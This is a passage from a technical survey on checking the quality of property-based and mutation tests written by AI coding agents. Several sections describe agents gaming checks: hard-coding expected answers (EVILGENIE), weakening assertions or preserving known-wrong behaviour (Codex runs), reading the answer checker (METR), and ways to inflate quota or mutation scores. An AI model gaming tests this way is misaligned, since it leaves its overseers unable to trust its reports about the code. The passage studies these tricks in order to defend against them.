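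Goldstein and colleagues extended the idea to lists and trees, where a combination can be a pattern such as "true, with a false somewhere after it". They first tried small fixed sets of tests that covered every combination once. Even with four-way coverage, these didn't reliably catch all the bugs in their trial system. Choosing among randomly generated inputs did work. Their tool, QuickCover, generates several candidates, scores each one and runs only the best. A combination that earlier tests have covered n times adds 1/(n + 1) to a candidate's score, so a new combination adds the most and each repeat adds less.

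On 19 faults planted in an evaluator for a small programming language, QuickCover needed on average about a tenth as many tests as plain QuickCheck. On a real fault in the Haskell compiler GHC, it reduced the average number of tests from 21,268 to 14,895 and the time from 193 seconds to 149. The scoring takes time, so the method helps mainly when tests are slow or developers run them repeatedly. For a fast function like `find`, a few quotas on pairs are probably enough.

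Branch coverage is the share of branches in the program's code that the tests execute. Nobody has to name input classes for it, and it can expose a special case that the specification doesn't mention, such as a separate routine for long lists. But a program has no branch for a case that its author forgot. The `find` that always returns −1 reaches full coverage on its first call. A binary search that starts with its upper limit one place too low might also reach full coverage, since ordinary lists exercise all of its branches. Requiring tests to cover input classes would catch both faults, provided the oracle is sound, but would miss any case that nobody thought to name. None of these measures shows whether the test judged the output correctly; planted faults are more useful for that.

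### Boundary cases in tests written by agents

*Understanding the Characteristics of LLM-Generated Property-Based Tests in Exploring Edge Cases* (Tanaka, Tanaka and colleagues, 2025) compared property tests with ordinary example tests, both written by Claude Sonnet 4, on 16 small Python functions. The functions were standard solutions to HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and a larger test suite had exposed faults in all of them. After the researchers removed incorrect tests, each kind caught 11 of the 16 faults, and together they caught 13.

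The property tests missed faults largely because of their input ranges. One function should return x if n is prime and y otherwise, but it returned x when n was zero or negative. Every property test for it required n to be at least 1, so none could find the fault, while the example tests tried 0, −1 and −7. In another function, the property tests never generated the string of two spaces that exposed the fault. The property tests did better on a slow Fibonacci function because they went up to n = 100 and timed out, while the example tests stopped at 35. Both kinds of test missed a fault that occurred when n = 0 and p = 1 together, and separate quotas for each value would not have been enough to catch it. Tanaka and colleagues recommend generating combinations of boundary values automatically.

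Sixteen functions are too few to show that either kind of test is better. The prompts also differed, since the example-test prompt had a category for edge cases and the property-test prompt mentioned them in a single line. The result does support using both kinds together. Hypothesis makes this easy with its `@example` decorator, which adds fixed inputs to a property test.

An agent may also narrow its inputs because its instructions encourage it. *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, 2025) prints the full prompt for Agentic-PBT. The prompt includes a preference for missing valid inputs over drawing invalid ones, followed by the words "90% is good enough." For `find`, an agent could leave out every case with duplicates and still cover well over 90% of the inputs in either column of the table. The prompt's suggested fixes for a false alarm are raising a minimum value,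 adding a filter or using `assume`. It also contains a warning against needless restrictions and an instruction to check that a passing test uses diverse inputs, but nothing measures whether it does.

The approach worked well for finding bugs. Across 933 modules in 100 Python packages, the agent produced 984 bug reports at an average cost of $5.56 each. Maaz and colleagues judged 18 of the 21 reports that scored highest on a later ranking to be valid. One described a NumPy function that draws random numbers from a distribution with no negative values, but sometimes returned negative numbers when the mean was very large. The agent's test drew only means of 100 million or more, so a narrow generator can help if it focuses on inputs that trigger a bug. A required class of inputs would make the choice of range visible.

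Naziri and colleagues tested Agentic-PBT more widely, on two programs in each of five domains: deep-learning libraries, databases, system software, compilers and engines that serve language models. With Claude Opus 5, Agentic-PBT wrote about a third as many tests as a simpler tool, Proptest-AI (2,352 versus 6,853), but covered more branches in seven of the ten programs.

Specialized fuzzers covered more branches than Agentic-PBT on some programs. In 12-hour runs on the compilers GCC and Clang and the database PostgreSQL, Agentic-PBT reached 73% to 85% of the branches that the best fuzzer reached, although its tests targeted only 30 features of each program. The fuzzer MetaMut caused 23 compiler crashes and Agentic-PBT caused 4, with none in common. On 50 functions of the deep-learning library PyTorch, Agentic-PBT covered 1.1 times as many branches as one fuzzer and 1.4 times as many as another.

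Tests need to check results as well as reach more code. Naziri and colleagues reported 180 bugs. Maintainers had confirmed 109, including 65 new ones, and rejected three. Only 24 of the 180 were crashes, hangs or uncaught exceptions. The other 156 were wrong results, which a fuzzer that looks only for crashes would miss even if it executed the faulty line. In a sample of 500 of the agent's tests, weighted to represent them all, 54% mainly checked a single outcome against a stated condition and 41% compared the outcome with that of another run or implementation. Only 6% mainly tested the invalid side of the boundary, by checking that the program rejects invalid input.

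Several of the bugs were at boundaries that a list of classes could easily have named. In the database ArangoDB, a function that replaces text within a string returned null when given an empty string. A PostgreSQL test drew its sort keys from only five integers and null, so rows often tied, and the failing input had a tie. An agent can also find a boundary fault and then leave that case out of its final test. While testing PyTorch's `ifftshift`, which rearranges the elements of an array, the agent reported a failure for calls with no dimensions to rearrange. Its final test no longer generates such calls, so anyone who kept the test but not the report would see it pass, but the test would not have met a quota for calls with no dimensions.

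### Meeting every quota with a bad test

The easiest way to defeat a quota is to define the class loosely. If the agent writes the labels, it can define "x last" as `x <= xs[-1]`, which is true of every successful search and many failed ones. It can also set the quota to zero or change the settings of the statistical check. For example, lowering QuickCheck's tolerance from 0.9 to 0.01 reduces the number of hits required to meet a 10% quota in 100 tests from 27 to 3.

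Even with correct labels, a single input can satisfy several quotas. Searching for 7 in [7] counts as one element, x first and x last. This generator meets all six quotas with three fixed inputs:

```python
@given(st.sampled_from([([], 0), ([7], 7), ([3, 3], 3)]))
```

A `find` that looks only at the first element passes:

```python
def find(xs, x):
    return 0 if xs[:1] == [x] else -1
```

Quotas should therefore count distinct inputs, and some should require combinations of conditions. For example, requiring cases where x is the last element of a list with at least two different values would expose this `find`, since [1, 2] with x = 2 is such a case. An agent could still hard-code a few dozen inputs, but that would take more work than writing a real test.

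A test can also generate the boundary input without checking the result. A line such as `if xs and x == xs[-1]: return`, placed after the labels, keeps coverage perfect but hides the fault in the last position. A test that Agentic-PBT wrote for the date library's `easter` function has a similar problem. As printed in the paper's appendix, the test tries every calendar and asserts that the date is a Sunday in March or April, but the assertions are inside a block that ends with `except Exception: pass`. A failed assertion in Python is an exception, so the test discards its own failures. The accompanying report lists the year 2480 as a failing input, so the agent presumably found the failure some other way.

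In *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, Maaz and colleagues describe a run in which the agent caught this mistake. Its test had passed, but when the agent reviewed the test, it noticed that the whole test was wrapped in a block that suppressed errors. After the agent removed the block, the test failed and revealed a bug. To catch such cases without relying on the agent, the harness can use code outside the agent's test file to record an input's class only after the oracle has returned a pass or fail result for that input.

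### Deriving the classes from the specification

Someone other than the test's author should choose the classes, preferably before the tests exist. Arts and colleagues give this job to application experts. They tested a laboratory equipment booking system whose central data structure is a timeline of non-overlapping bookings. The experts' requirements included timelines with more than ten bookings and bookings that run across the end of a year. A generator built by the textbook method produced an empty timeline about 70% of the time and scored 0% on all but one of the requirements. The developers then rewrote the generator until it met every requirement. Because the requirements were separate from the properties, the experts didn't have to inspect the statistics after every change.

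For `find`, the classes follow from the wording of the specification. It takes "a list", so the list may be empty or have one element. It returns "an index", which has a first and a last possible value. "In ascending order" permits equal neighbours, which gives the class of duplicates. Duplicates also affect the oracle, because the specification allows any matching index and a test that requires the first one would raise a false alarm. "−1 if there is none" gives the class with x absent, which should be split into three classes, with x below every element, above every element or between two of them. Otherwise, a generator could meet the quota for absent values without testing the ends.

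The same method works for larger programs when they have good manuals. Naziri and colleagues found that documentation stated the property behind 78% of Agentic-PBT's tests. The manual for cronie, a program that runs jobs on a schedule, allows a step after an asterisk, so `*/2` in the weekday field means every second day. From that rule, a test writer could derive one class of inputs for each field of the schedule. The agent's test for the rule found that a cronie tool listed a Monday midnight run for a job that should run only on Sundays, Tuesdays, Thursdays and Saturdays.

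An agent can safely propose more classes, since an extra quota can only make the test stricter. Removing a class, loosening its definition or lowering its quota should need a person's approval. People also make mistakes in these definitions. Arts and colleagues wanted a user name generator that never produced a name with more than four spaces. The code they print checks only that at least one generated name has fewer than four spaces, which almost any generator would pass.

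## Mutants that the properties must kill

Discard limits and coverage quotas examine a test's inputs. Mutation testing examines whether the test fails when the program is wrong, which takes both an input that triggers the fault and an oracle that rejects the result. It has four steps:

1. A tool, a person or a language model makes the mutants, each with one deliberate fault.
2. The tests run on the original program, where they should pass, and then on every mutant.
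3. The tests kill each mutant on which at least one of them fails. The share they kill is the mutation score.
4. Someone inspects the survivors. A mutant can survive because no generated input triggered its fault, because the oracle accepted a wrong result, or because the change does no harm.

Planted faults are usually tiny, though real bugs are often larger. The usual justification for using them anyway is the coupling effect, the hypothesis that tests sensitive enough to catch all the simple errors in a program will also catch more complex ones (Chang, Fang and colleagues, 2026, *Test vs Mutant*).

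### Five mutants of the binary search

A correct `find` looks like this:

```python
def find(xs, x):
    lo, hi = 0, len(xs) - 1
    while lo <= hi:
        mid = (lo + hi) // 2
        if xs[mid] == x:
            return mid
        if xs[mid] < x:
            lo = mid + 1
        else:
            hi = mid - 1
    return -1
```

The table shows five mutants and two oracles. When `find` returns −1, the original oracle checks nothing, while the full oracle checks that x is absent. The last column gives the chance that one generated input kills the mutant under the full oracle, assuming list lengths are spread evenly from 0 to 5 and x comes from the list about half the time.

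| Mutant | Can the original oracle kill it? | Can the full oracle kill it? | Chance per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: the whole body becomes `return -1` | No | Yes | 42% |
| B: the loop runs `while lo < hi` | No | Yes | 26% |
| C: `hi` starts at `len(xs) - 2` | No | Yes | 19% |
| D: `return lo` replaces `return mid` | Yes | Yes | 6.5% |
| E: the midpoint rounds up, `(lo + hi + 1) // 2` | No | No | 0% |

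Mutants A, B and C go wrong only by returning −1 for a value that is in the list, so the original oracle misses them. Mutant D can return an index that holds a different value, which both oracles reject.

Killing D also requires a suitable input. In lists of one or two elements, `lo` and `mid` are always equal when the search succeeds, so the fault appears only in longer lists, for example when searching for 2 in [1, 2, 3]. If the original test uses the same lengths and integers between −1,000 and 1,000, about one accepted input in 25,000 kills D, so a run of 100 accepted inputs misses it 99.6% of the time. The better generator misses it about 0.1% of the time. So when a mutant survives a property test, the developer should check the generator as well as the oracle.

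### Equivalent mutants

Mutant E survives because it is a correct binary search. The rounded-up midpoint always lies between `lo` and `hi`, and each comparison discards only elements that can't be x. The result can differ when the list has duplicates. For example, when searching for 7 in [7, 7], the original returns 0 and the mutant returns 1. Both indices are acceptable, so a test that kills E rejects correct code.

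Many researchers define equivalent mutants more narrowly, as those that behave exactly like the original. By that definition E is an ordinary mutant, and its survival counts against every correct test. For property tests, it is better to judge equivalence by the specification.

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation*, define the mutation score with the useless mutants removed. If C is the set of mutants that compile, D the duplicates, E the equivalent mutants and K the killed ones, then:

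*mutation score = |K| / |C − D − E|*

For `find`, the original oracle can score at most 1/4 and the full oracle 4/4. If the equivalent mutant were counted, the maximum scores would be 1/5 and 4/5, and an agent told to reach 100% could do so only by writing a false test.

No method can identify every equivalent mutant. Suppose a program runs a computation Q and then returns 0, and its mutant runs Q and returns 1. The two behave identically only if Q runs forever, because then neither returns anything. A procedure that could always decide equivalence could therefore decide whether any computation stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

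Cases like E are often easy to judge, but someone has to spend time on them. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (Kiele, Saad and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that 5–20% of mutants are equivalent. Wang and colleagues consider the share negligible in practice and leave it out of their calculations. If 20% of mutants are equivalent, a score of 80% could mean that the properties killed every mutant that can be killed.

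### Rules, language models and requirements

Rule-based tools such as mutmut, for Python, make mechanical edits like flipping a comparison or changing a number. Mutants B and C are typical. These tools generate mutants with little compute and no understanding of the program, but many of the mutants fail almost any test.

Kiele and colleagues compared mutmut with language models on small Python functions that came with only a few tests each. They counted a mutant as useful if it passed those tests but failed at least one test in a much larger suite. Such a mutant exposes a gap in the small set of tests and can't be equivalent to the original function. On two sets of problems, 4.4% and 5.7% of mutmut's mutants were useful. For models that saw only the problem and its solution, the rates were 12.2% and 23.0%. When the models also saw the tests and were told to write mutants that would pass them,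 the rates rose to 87.7% and 79.1%.

Models can also make mutants that resemble real bugs more closely. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on mutants that behave like known bugs and prompted them with similar cases from a collection of 130,000 bug fixes. On 1,991 Java bugs, the tests that expose the real bug also detected the mutants generated for it at a rate of 92.61%, compared with 57.86% for an earlier method. A stricter measure compares the tests that fail on the mutant with those that fail on the real bug, where 1 means exactly the same tests. The new method averaged 0.38 and the earlier one 0.26, so most mutants were still quite different from the bugs they stood for.

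A realistic mutant may still break nothing that the specification mentions. *Lolbench* (Peng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by deriving its mutants from the requirements. The benchmark asks agents to implement written proposals for large systems such as the Python interpreter. To check its tests, the researchers altered one section of a proposal, had a model change the correct solution to match, and kept the resulting mutant only if it violated the original proposal. Of the 1,688 mutants, 1,205 got a value, condition or boundary wrong, 325 changed the program's structure or flow, and 158 left out a capability entirely.

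The projects' own tests killed 61.08% of these mutants. Peng and colleagues then had agents write 622 tests aimed at the surviving mutants, plus 132 to increase code coverage, and the combined suite killed 95.97%. Each new test had to assert the outcome that the proposal requires, not just that the result differs from the mutant's. For mutant A, `assert find([5], 5) != -1` would break this rule, since it would accept any other wrong index. The 95.97% is weak evidence of how the suite would do on new mutants, because the agents wrote most of the added tests to kill these ones.

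### Wrong outputs fed straight to the property

A checker can also test an oracle without changing the program, by altering the correct output for an input and running the oracle on that input and the altered output. *Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) does this for formal specifications of Java methods, in which a precondition describes the valid inputs and a postcondition serves as the oracle.

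For an integer output, the wrong outputs are nearby values, such as one or two more or less. Searching for 3 in [1, 3, 5] should return 1, so they would be −1, 0, 2 and 3. The original oracle for `find` rejects 0 and 2 because those positions hold other values, and 3 because it is off the end of the list, but it accepts −1. It rejects 75% of the wrong outputs, yet it would pass a `find` that always returns −1. A developer therefore has to check which wrong outputs an oracle accepts, as well as how many.

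This method separates the oracle from the generator, which helps a developer work out why a mutant survived. It also avoids running slow or endless mutants. But it can't show whether the generator ever produces the input in question, and an altered output may still be correct, for example when a list has duplicates.

Misu and colleagues report four scores:

- Precondition correctness is the share of valid inputs that the precondition accepts.
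- Precondition completeness is the share of invalid inputs that it rejects.
- Postcondition correctness is the share of correct outputs that the postcondition accepts.
- Postcondition completeness is the share of wrong outputs that it rejects.

A property test that filters out every case with x in the last position would lose points on precondition correctness, even if its oracle were perfect.

They argue that a single kill score hides such differences. An earlier benchmark, FormalBench, reports the share of mutants for which an automatic verifier fails to prove the specification. One model scored 100% although it succeeded on only 0.1% of the tasks, because the score excludes specifications that don't verify on the original program. For a method that swaps upper and lower case, a postcondition that accepts any result scored 9%, because the verifier could not prove a range check in the mutated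 code. An exact postcondition scored only 94%, because two of the 33 mutants were equivalent to the original program.

On a sample of 55 specifications, only 27% of FormalBench's kills came from a postcondition that rejected the mutant. Another 32% came from timeouts and 40% from other verification failures. FormalBench's single score still ranked these specifications well, and its correlation with human ratings of completeness was 0.72, against 0.45 for Misu and colleagues' measure. The score is reasonable for comparing specifications, but it gives an agent little help in deciding what to repair.

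Misu and colleagues gave the four scores to OpenAI's Codex, Claude Code and an agent of their own, then graded the final specifications on test cases the agents had not seen. With the scores, the share of tasks on which both postcondition scores reached 75% rose for every agent on both benchmarks. Codex's share rose from 60% to 75% on one and from 25% to 41% on the other. However, three of the six gains were small enough to be chance. Stronger postconditions are also harder to prove, and on the harder benchmark the share of Claude Code's specifications that verified fell from 68% to 45%.

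### How many mutants agents' tests kill

*TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, October 2026) is the largest test of whether agents can turn a specification into strong tests. It covers 165 open-source command-line programs written in Rust, Go, C and C++. The agent gets a specification, typically about 5,600 words long, but not the program. It has up to six hours to write a complete test suite. The suite need not include property tests.

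The researchers started with existing programs and their reference tests. For each program, a coding agent first wrote a specification that covered everything the tests check. Other agents then each changed the program to violate the requirement behind one reference test. The researchers kept the most precise of these mutants and refined them. They also repaired the specifications until errors in them caused fewer than 5% of the failures among newly generated tests.

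Each program has an average of 74 mutants, 73% of which fail exactly one reference test. The reference tests kill every mutant, so a perfect score is possible.

A test that fails on every program would kill every mutant. Before counting kills, TestSuiteBench therefore runs each suite three times on the reference program and drops any test that fails or gives inconsistent results. It separately reports validity, the share of tests that pass on the reference. Agents are told to write many small tests, because one wrong assertion disqualifies the whole test.

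| Model | Mutants killed | Validity | Reference tests passed by its own program | Cost per test suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.5% | 96.1% | 91.8% | $10.56 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.1% | 94.3% | 92.7% | $2.18 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.9% | 88.2% | 86.2% | $1.63 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.7% | 94.4% | 86.9% | $0.89 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 28.6% | 78.1% | 66.8% | $0.14 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.3% | 74.1% | 65.4% | $0.03 |

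Almost all of Claude Opus 5's tests were right about the program, but they missed nearly half the broken requirements. Its suites would have looked excellent if only validity had been measured. The fourth column comes from a separate task in which the same models wrote programs from the same specifications. The best models passed over 90% of the reference tests, so they must have understood most of what the specifications required.

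When GPT-5.6 Sol also had the compiled reference program, its validity rose from 94.4% to 98.4%, but its mutation score rose only from 37.7% to 38.1%, so uncertainty about the right answer was evidently not keeping the score low. Its suites were about a fifth the size of the reference suites, and its mutation score rose with reasoning effort, from 31.3% at the lowest setting to 46.5% at the highest. But Claude Opus 5 wrote nearly as many tests as the reference suites contain, so the number of tests doesn't fully explain the scores.

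Egashira and colleagues found that agents often tested the main function of a program but not combinations of inputs. For instance, the search tool ast-grep accepts several files at once, and one mutant ignores the second. GPT-5.6 Sol tested the command with only one file, so it missed this mutant. Other mutants survived because of weak oracles. Claude Opus 5's test checked only that a generated script was long and mentioned certain commands, so it missed a mutant that produced a script for the wrong command shell. Together, the suites of Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash killed 59% of all mutants, only slightly more than the 54% that Opus's suite killed alone.

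The scores could overstate performance in everyday work, because most projects have much poorer specifications. On 30 programs with extensive developer documentation, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 25.5% when given the benchmark's specifications and 4.0% when given the documentation. The scores could also be too low, because the researchers chose narrow mutants that few tests can detect, and real faults may be easier to find.

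Agents look much better on rule-based mutants of code they can read. In *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests?* (November 2026), Pasternak, Langley and colleagues removed the human-written tests from 240 projects in Python, C++ and Rust, had three agents write new ones, and made up to 120 small edits to each project. To measure vacuous tests, they also replaced every function body with a stub that does nothing and counted the tests that still passed.

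| Author of the tests | Mutation score | Vacuous tests | Average number of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Claude Opus 5) | 81.8% | 13.5% | 299 |
| Cursor (Grok 4.6) | 77.6% | 12.3% | 162 |
| Codex (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 72.4% | 8.1% | 47 |
| Human developers | 62.5% | 10.7% | 263 |

All three agents' tests killed more mutants than the human developers' tests, except on the largest projects, where Codex only matched the developers. Averaged over the agents, the rate of vacuous tests was about the same as for people. Some of these tests may still be good. For example, a test that `find` returns −1 for an empty list also passes on a stub that always returns −1. A vacuous result is therefore best treated as a reason to inspect the test.

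Claude Opus 5 scored 81.8% in this study and 55.5% on TestSuiteBench. The agents in this study could read the code, the projects had at most 10,000 lines, and the mutants were not selected to be hard to kill. Mutation scores are therefore comparable only when the mutants and conditions are the same, so a team that sets a minimum score has to specify both.

*SWE Atlas* uses a do-nothing stub as the only mutant for each task. The agent lists the tests it added, which must pass on the original and fail on the stub. For `find`, this would mean testing against mutant A alone. A judge model also checks the tests against an expert-written list of required cases. The models passed the stub check roughly 10 to 15 percentage points more often than they satisfied the experts' list. They seldom tested what a function should not do or what it should leave unchanged. The full oracle for `find` has the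 same gap, because it would accept a `find` that returns the right index but also adds an element to the list.

Agents also write tests when they fix bugs. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) planted 1,962 faults in code that agents had repaired. The agents' new tests caught 68.1% of the faults, the existing tests in the same files caught 45.6%, and the benchmark's tests caught 77.1%. The agents' tests were worth keeping because they also caught 102 faults that the benchmark's tests missed.

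### Hardening a property with wrong programs

None of those studies focuses on property tests. *Beyond Superficial Tests* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes PROBE, a system built for property tests. One agent writes a property test. Once the test passes on the real function, another agent tries to write a wrong function that also passes. If it succeeds, the system uses the wrong function to strengthen the property and repeats the cycle, up to a set limit.

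Mutant A is the obvious wrong function for the original test of `find`, and it would lead to the added condition about −1. If the generator then drew only lists such as [0, 1, 2], the next wrong function could be a `find` that returns x. An attacker of this kind isn't limited to small edits, so it can expose weaknesses that no one-line mutant would.

Li and colleagues compared mutation scores using 695 rule-based mutants of 82 functions from four Python libraries. PROBE raised Qwen3-80B's score from 68.20% to 77.99%, and raised the scores of DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5 by 5 to 6 points. Claude Code, running the older Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 70.79%. In a separate comparison, removing the search for wrong functions lowered PROBE's score by 7.5 to 11.6 points, depending on the model, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from this step.

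Three doctoral students also judged whether 20 randomly chosen tests from each of several systems were correct. They accepted all 20 of Claude Code's tests, 19 of PROBE's, 14 from GPT-5 with extra context about the code and 13 from DeepSeek-V3.2. Claude Code's tests killed fewer mutants than PROBE's. Twenty tests are too few to establish a difference between 19 and 20, but pressure to strengthen a property can plausibly make it false. PROBE's one mistake involved a mathematics library function documented as returning "<" if a < b. PROBE tested for ordinary numerical order, but the function compares how fast expressions grow and treats all positive powers of x as equal.

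The stronger properties also found real bugs. Li and colleagues reported 56 problems in widely used Python libraries, and the developers confirmed 45.

### Killing mutants with a bad test

A test that contains only `assert False` gets a perfect mutation score because it fails on every mutant. Requiring tests to pass on the original program excludes this test, but can miss one that fails at random. A test that fails 20% of the time has a 51% chance of passing three runs on the original. Ten such tests that passed those runs would together kill about 89% of the mutants without checking the program's behavior. To prevent this, the checker can replay each failing input several times and count a kill only if the input always fails on the mutant and always passes on the original.

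A test can also fail on a mutant because the source code changed, even if the test doesn't detect the fault. In 20 of the TestSuiteBench programs, the specification quoted the exact source line that appeared in an error message. That location was different in every mutant, so a single test that checked it could have killed them all. Egashira and colleagues removed those details. An agent could also kill every mutant deliberately by writing a test that compares the source code with a saved copy. Running the tests on harmless variants, such as a reformatted program or mutant E, would expose this trick, because a correct test passes on them, but it would not expose a test that recognizes particular mutants.

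Requiring tests to pass on the original code makes the mutation score misleading when that code is wrong. Suppose the agent's own `find` starts `hi` at `len(xs) - 2`, as in mutant C. The agent runs it on a few dozen inputs, records the outputs and writes tests asserting that they stay the same. These tests pass, and they kill nearly every mutant that changes a recorded output. One mutant repairs the bug by changing the 2 to a 1. The recorded tests kill that mutant too, which raises their score, while a correct test fails on the original and is excluded from the score.

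Pasternak and colleagues found related failures when they examined 675 runs of Codex. In 75 of them, the agent kept a faulty oracle, for example by preserving behaviour it had recognized as wrong or by weakening an assertion so much that it no longer checked the intended property. The remedy is to take expected results from the specification, as Peng and colleagues required, and to run the tests on a separate program that the team trusts. That program may have bugs too. In TestSuiteBench, for example, any bugs that remain in the reference programs count as correct behaviour.

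If the agent can see the mutants, it can write one example for each. Two fixed cases are enough for `find`:

```python
def test_find():
    assert find([7], 7) == 0
    assert find([1, 2, 3], 2) == 1
```

The first assertion kills mutants A, B and C, and the second kills D. The score is 100%, but this function passes too:

```python
def find(xs, x):
    return len(xs) // 2
```

The remedy is to score the tests on mutants made after the agent has finished, preferably by a model that has read the tests and tries to get past them. This matters even more if the mutation score is also a training reward. Chang and colleagues set a test-writing agent against a mutant-writing agent, and their system detected 8.56% more real faults than the best earlier method based on language models. But the agent can predict new mutants from a standard tool by running the tool itself, and a model that writes mutants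 will overlook some kinds of fault. The mutants can also be unfairly narrow. Unless told not to, the agent that made mutants for TestSuiteBench sometimes copied values from the reference test. One resulting program failed only for three particular domain names, so a good test that used other names would miss it.

An agent can also improve its score by declaring surviving mutants equivalent, so someone else should approve these claims. Finding an input on which the mutant violates the specification refutes the claim, but failing to find one doesn't prove it.

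A requirement that the program omits is the hardest for mutants to cover. Suppose the specification asked for the first matching index when x occurs more than once. The binary search above has no code for this to mutate, so a test can kill every mutant without checking it. Mutants made from the specification can cover such a requirement, as in the 158 cases where Peng and colleagues removed a whole capability, but they need a program that already has the capability.

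A reviewer can test the oracle without a mutant by giving it a wrong output. For example, the reviewer can write down the list [7, 7], the value 7 and the answer 1, and require the oracle to reject that answer. The reviewer still has to spot the requirement in the specification that makes 1 wrong, and the generator has to produce lists with duplicates before the property test can find the bug.

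## Comparison with a reference the agent has not seen

A reviewer who writes down a wrong output for `find` has to know what the right one would be. A held-out reference, which the team trusts and the agent can't read, supplies right answers for as many inputs as the team wants to run. Teams use hidden material of this kind in three ways:

| What the team runs | What a failure means |
|---|---|
| The agent's tests on a trusted program | The agent wrote a false property |
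| The agent's program and a reference, on the same new inputs | The agent's program is wrong |
| Hidden tests on the agent's program, once it passes the visible ones | The visible tests were too weak |

The right-hand column assumes that the reference is correct and that the comparison accepts every answer the specification allows. Either assumption can fail.

### How each comparison works

The team runs the agent's finished tests on a trusted program to find false properties. Suppose the agent's test asserts that `find(xs, x)` equals `xs.index(x)` whenever x is in the list. Python's `index` returns the first match, but the specification of `find` allows any match. The test fails on a trusted binary search if the generator draws [2, 2, 2] and 2, and the team sends the property back. TestSuiteBench applies the same filter before it counts kills.

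A linear scan, which checks the elements from left to right, always returns the first match, so this false property passes when the scan is the trusted program. Running the tests on two correct programs that break ties differently would catch the mistake.

A test that asserts nothing also passes this check. Vikram (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Write Good Property-Based Tests?*, evaluated models on 40 methods from Python libraries. GPT-4, the best model, took an average of 2.4 attempts with the best prompt to produce a runnable test whose assertions were true of the library. But it wrote correct tests for only 21% of the properties that the documentation supports. Newer models showed the same gap on TestSuiteBench.

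To find faults in the program, the team draws new inputs after the agent has finished, runs the agent's program and the reference on each one, and compares the answers. This check doesn't use the agent's tests, so weaknesses in them don't affect it. For example, if `find` never looks at the last element, it returns −1 when searching [0] for 0, while the reference scan returns 0.

The agent's program and the reference should run in separate processes. Otherwise the agent's program might call the reference and return its answer. NIST, the US standards agency, cites evaluations by the research organization METR in which models gained access to an implementation or answer used to check their work.

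The team runs hidden tests once the agent's program passes all the visible ones. For example, the `find` that returns `len(xs) // 2` passed both of the fixed tests in the previous section. If those were the visible tests, a hidden test that searches [1, 2, 3] for 3 would fail, because the function returns 1 instead of 2. The failure would show the team that the program is wrong and that the visible tests did not detect the error.

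### When both answers are right

The reference for `find` can be very simple:

```python
def scan(xs, x):
    for i, value in enumerate(xs):
        if value == x:
            return i
    return -1
```

The reference function, `scan`, is slow on long lists but easy to check by eye. Testing `find(xs, x) == scan(xs, x)` can reject a correct binary search. On [2, 2, 2] with x = 2, `find` looks at the middle element first and returns 1, while `scan` returns 0, and the specification allows both.

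How often the two correct programs disagree depends on the generator. When each list has three elements and x is chosen from the list, they disagree in 20% of searches if the elements come from only five values. If the elements come from 2,001 integers, the programs disagree in about one search in 2,000, so a run of 100 searches would usually pass but occasionally fail for no obvious reason.

Leaving duplicates out of the generator would stop the false alarms, but it would also drop a class of inputs that the test ought to cover. A better comparison relies on the reference only for what the specification determines:

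```python
def acceptable(xs, x, got):
    want = scan(xs, x)
    if want == -1 or got == -1:
        return got == want
    return 0 <= got < len(xs) and xs[got] == x
```

The scan now determines only whether x is in the list, and the last line checks the index. This is the full oracle from the earlier sections in another form, since Python also evaluates `x not in xs` by scanning the list. A reference therefore adds little to a good property for `find`, but it adds far more for a program like a file decoder, where no short rule determines the whole output.

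Plain equality causes the same trouble in published benchmarks. *EVILGENIE* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave coding agents 154 hard contest problems. In nine of them, the tests rejected some valid answers or contradicted the problem statement. One problem is to find any pair of numbers that meets a condition. When the input is 1, every pair (A, 1) qualifies, but the tests accept only (20250126, 1), which an honestly written program has almost no chance of producing.

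Agents cheated more on the nine ambiguous problems, hard-coding expected answers in 22% to 44% of runs, depending on the agent, compared with at most 2.1% on the other 145. The sample is small and the models date from 2025, but the incentive is clear. If a team requires `find` and the scan to return equal results, the quickest way for an agent to pass is to change a correct binary search to match an arbitrary choice in the reference.

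Differences are also common when the reference is a developer's own fix. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) studied bug fixes that three AI tools had written and that had passed the tests in SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark. For each fix, a language model was given the tool's version and the developers' version and tried to write a test that passed on one and failed on the other. It succeeded for 29.6% of the fixes.

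The researchers inspected by hand 77 of the fixes that behaved differently from the developers' and judged 28.6% to be certainly wrong. For example, one tool had to stop the mathematics library SymPy from wrongly rejecting valid coordinates as imaginary. Its fix switched off the check in the affected mode, so the library also accepted coordinates that were imaginary. Many other differences came from vague bug reports or from fixes that changed more behaviour than the developers' did. A gate that rejected every fix that differed would therefore have blocked many that nobody had shown to be wrong.

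### When the reference is wrong

A property can also be right when the reference is wrong. In *Can LLMs Test Their Own Code?*, Holloway, Wang and colleagues had language models write property tests for small Python problems and ran the tests on programs by Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4 and GPT-5.1. They call the method X-PBT. Between 2.8% and 15.3% of the programs that passed the unit tests failed a property. On one of the two benchmarks, 3.6% to 7.4% of the programs that had also passed a hidden test suite still failed a property.

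Models may test their own code too leniently, so the researchers also ran each model's tests on the other models' programs and found that this bias did not explain the rates. They also audited the failures by hand, and in 26% of them the property had exposed a bug in the benchmark's reference solution.

A filter that drops every test the reference fails would have dropped the properties that found those bugs. When the reference fails a test, a team should therefore use the specification to decide, by hand or with a third program, whether the test or the reference is wrong.

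Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, built such a procedure to audit the hidden tests of AtCoder, a programming contest site. For each of 106 problems, a coding agent read the problem statement and one accepted solution, then wrote test inputs, of which the audit used at most 50. It never saw the official tests or the programs under audit. The researchers ran those inputs on 20,375 submissions that AtCoder had accepted. They counted a submission as wrong only after several checks:

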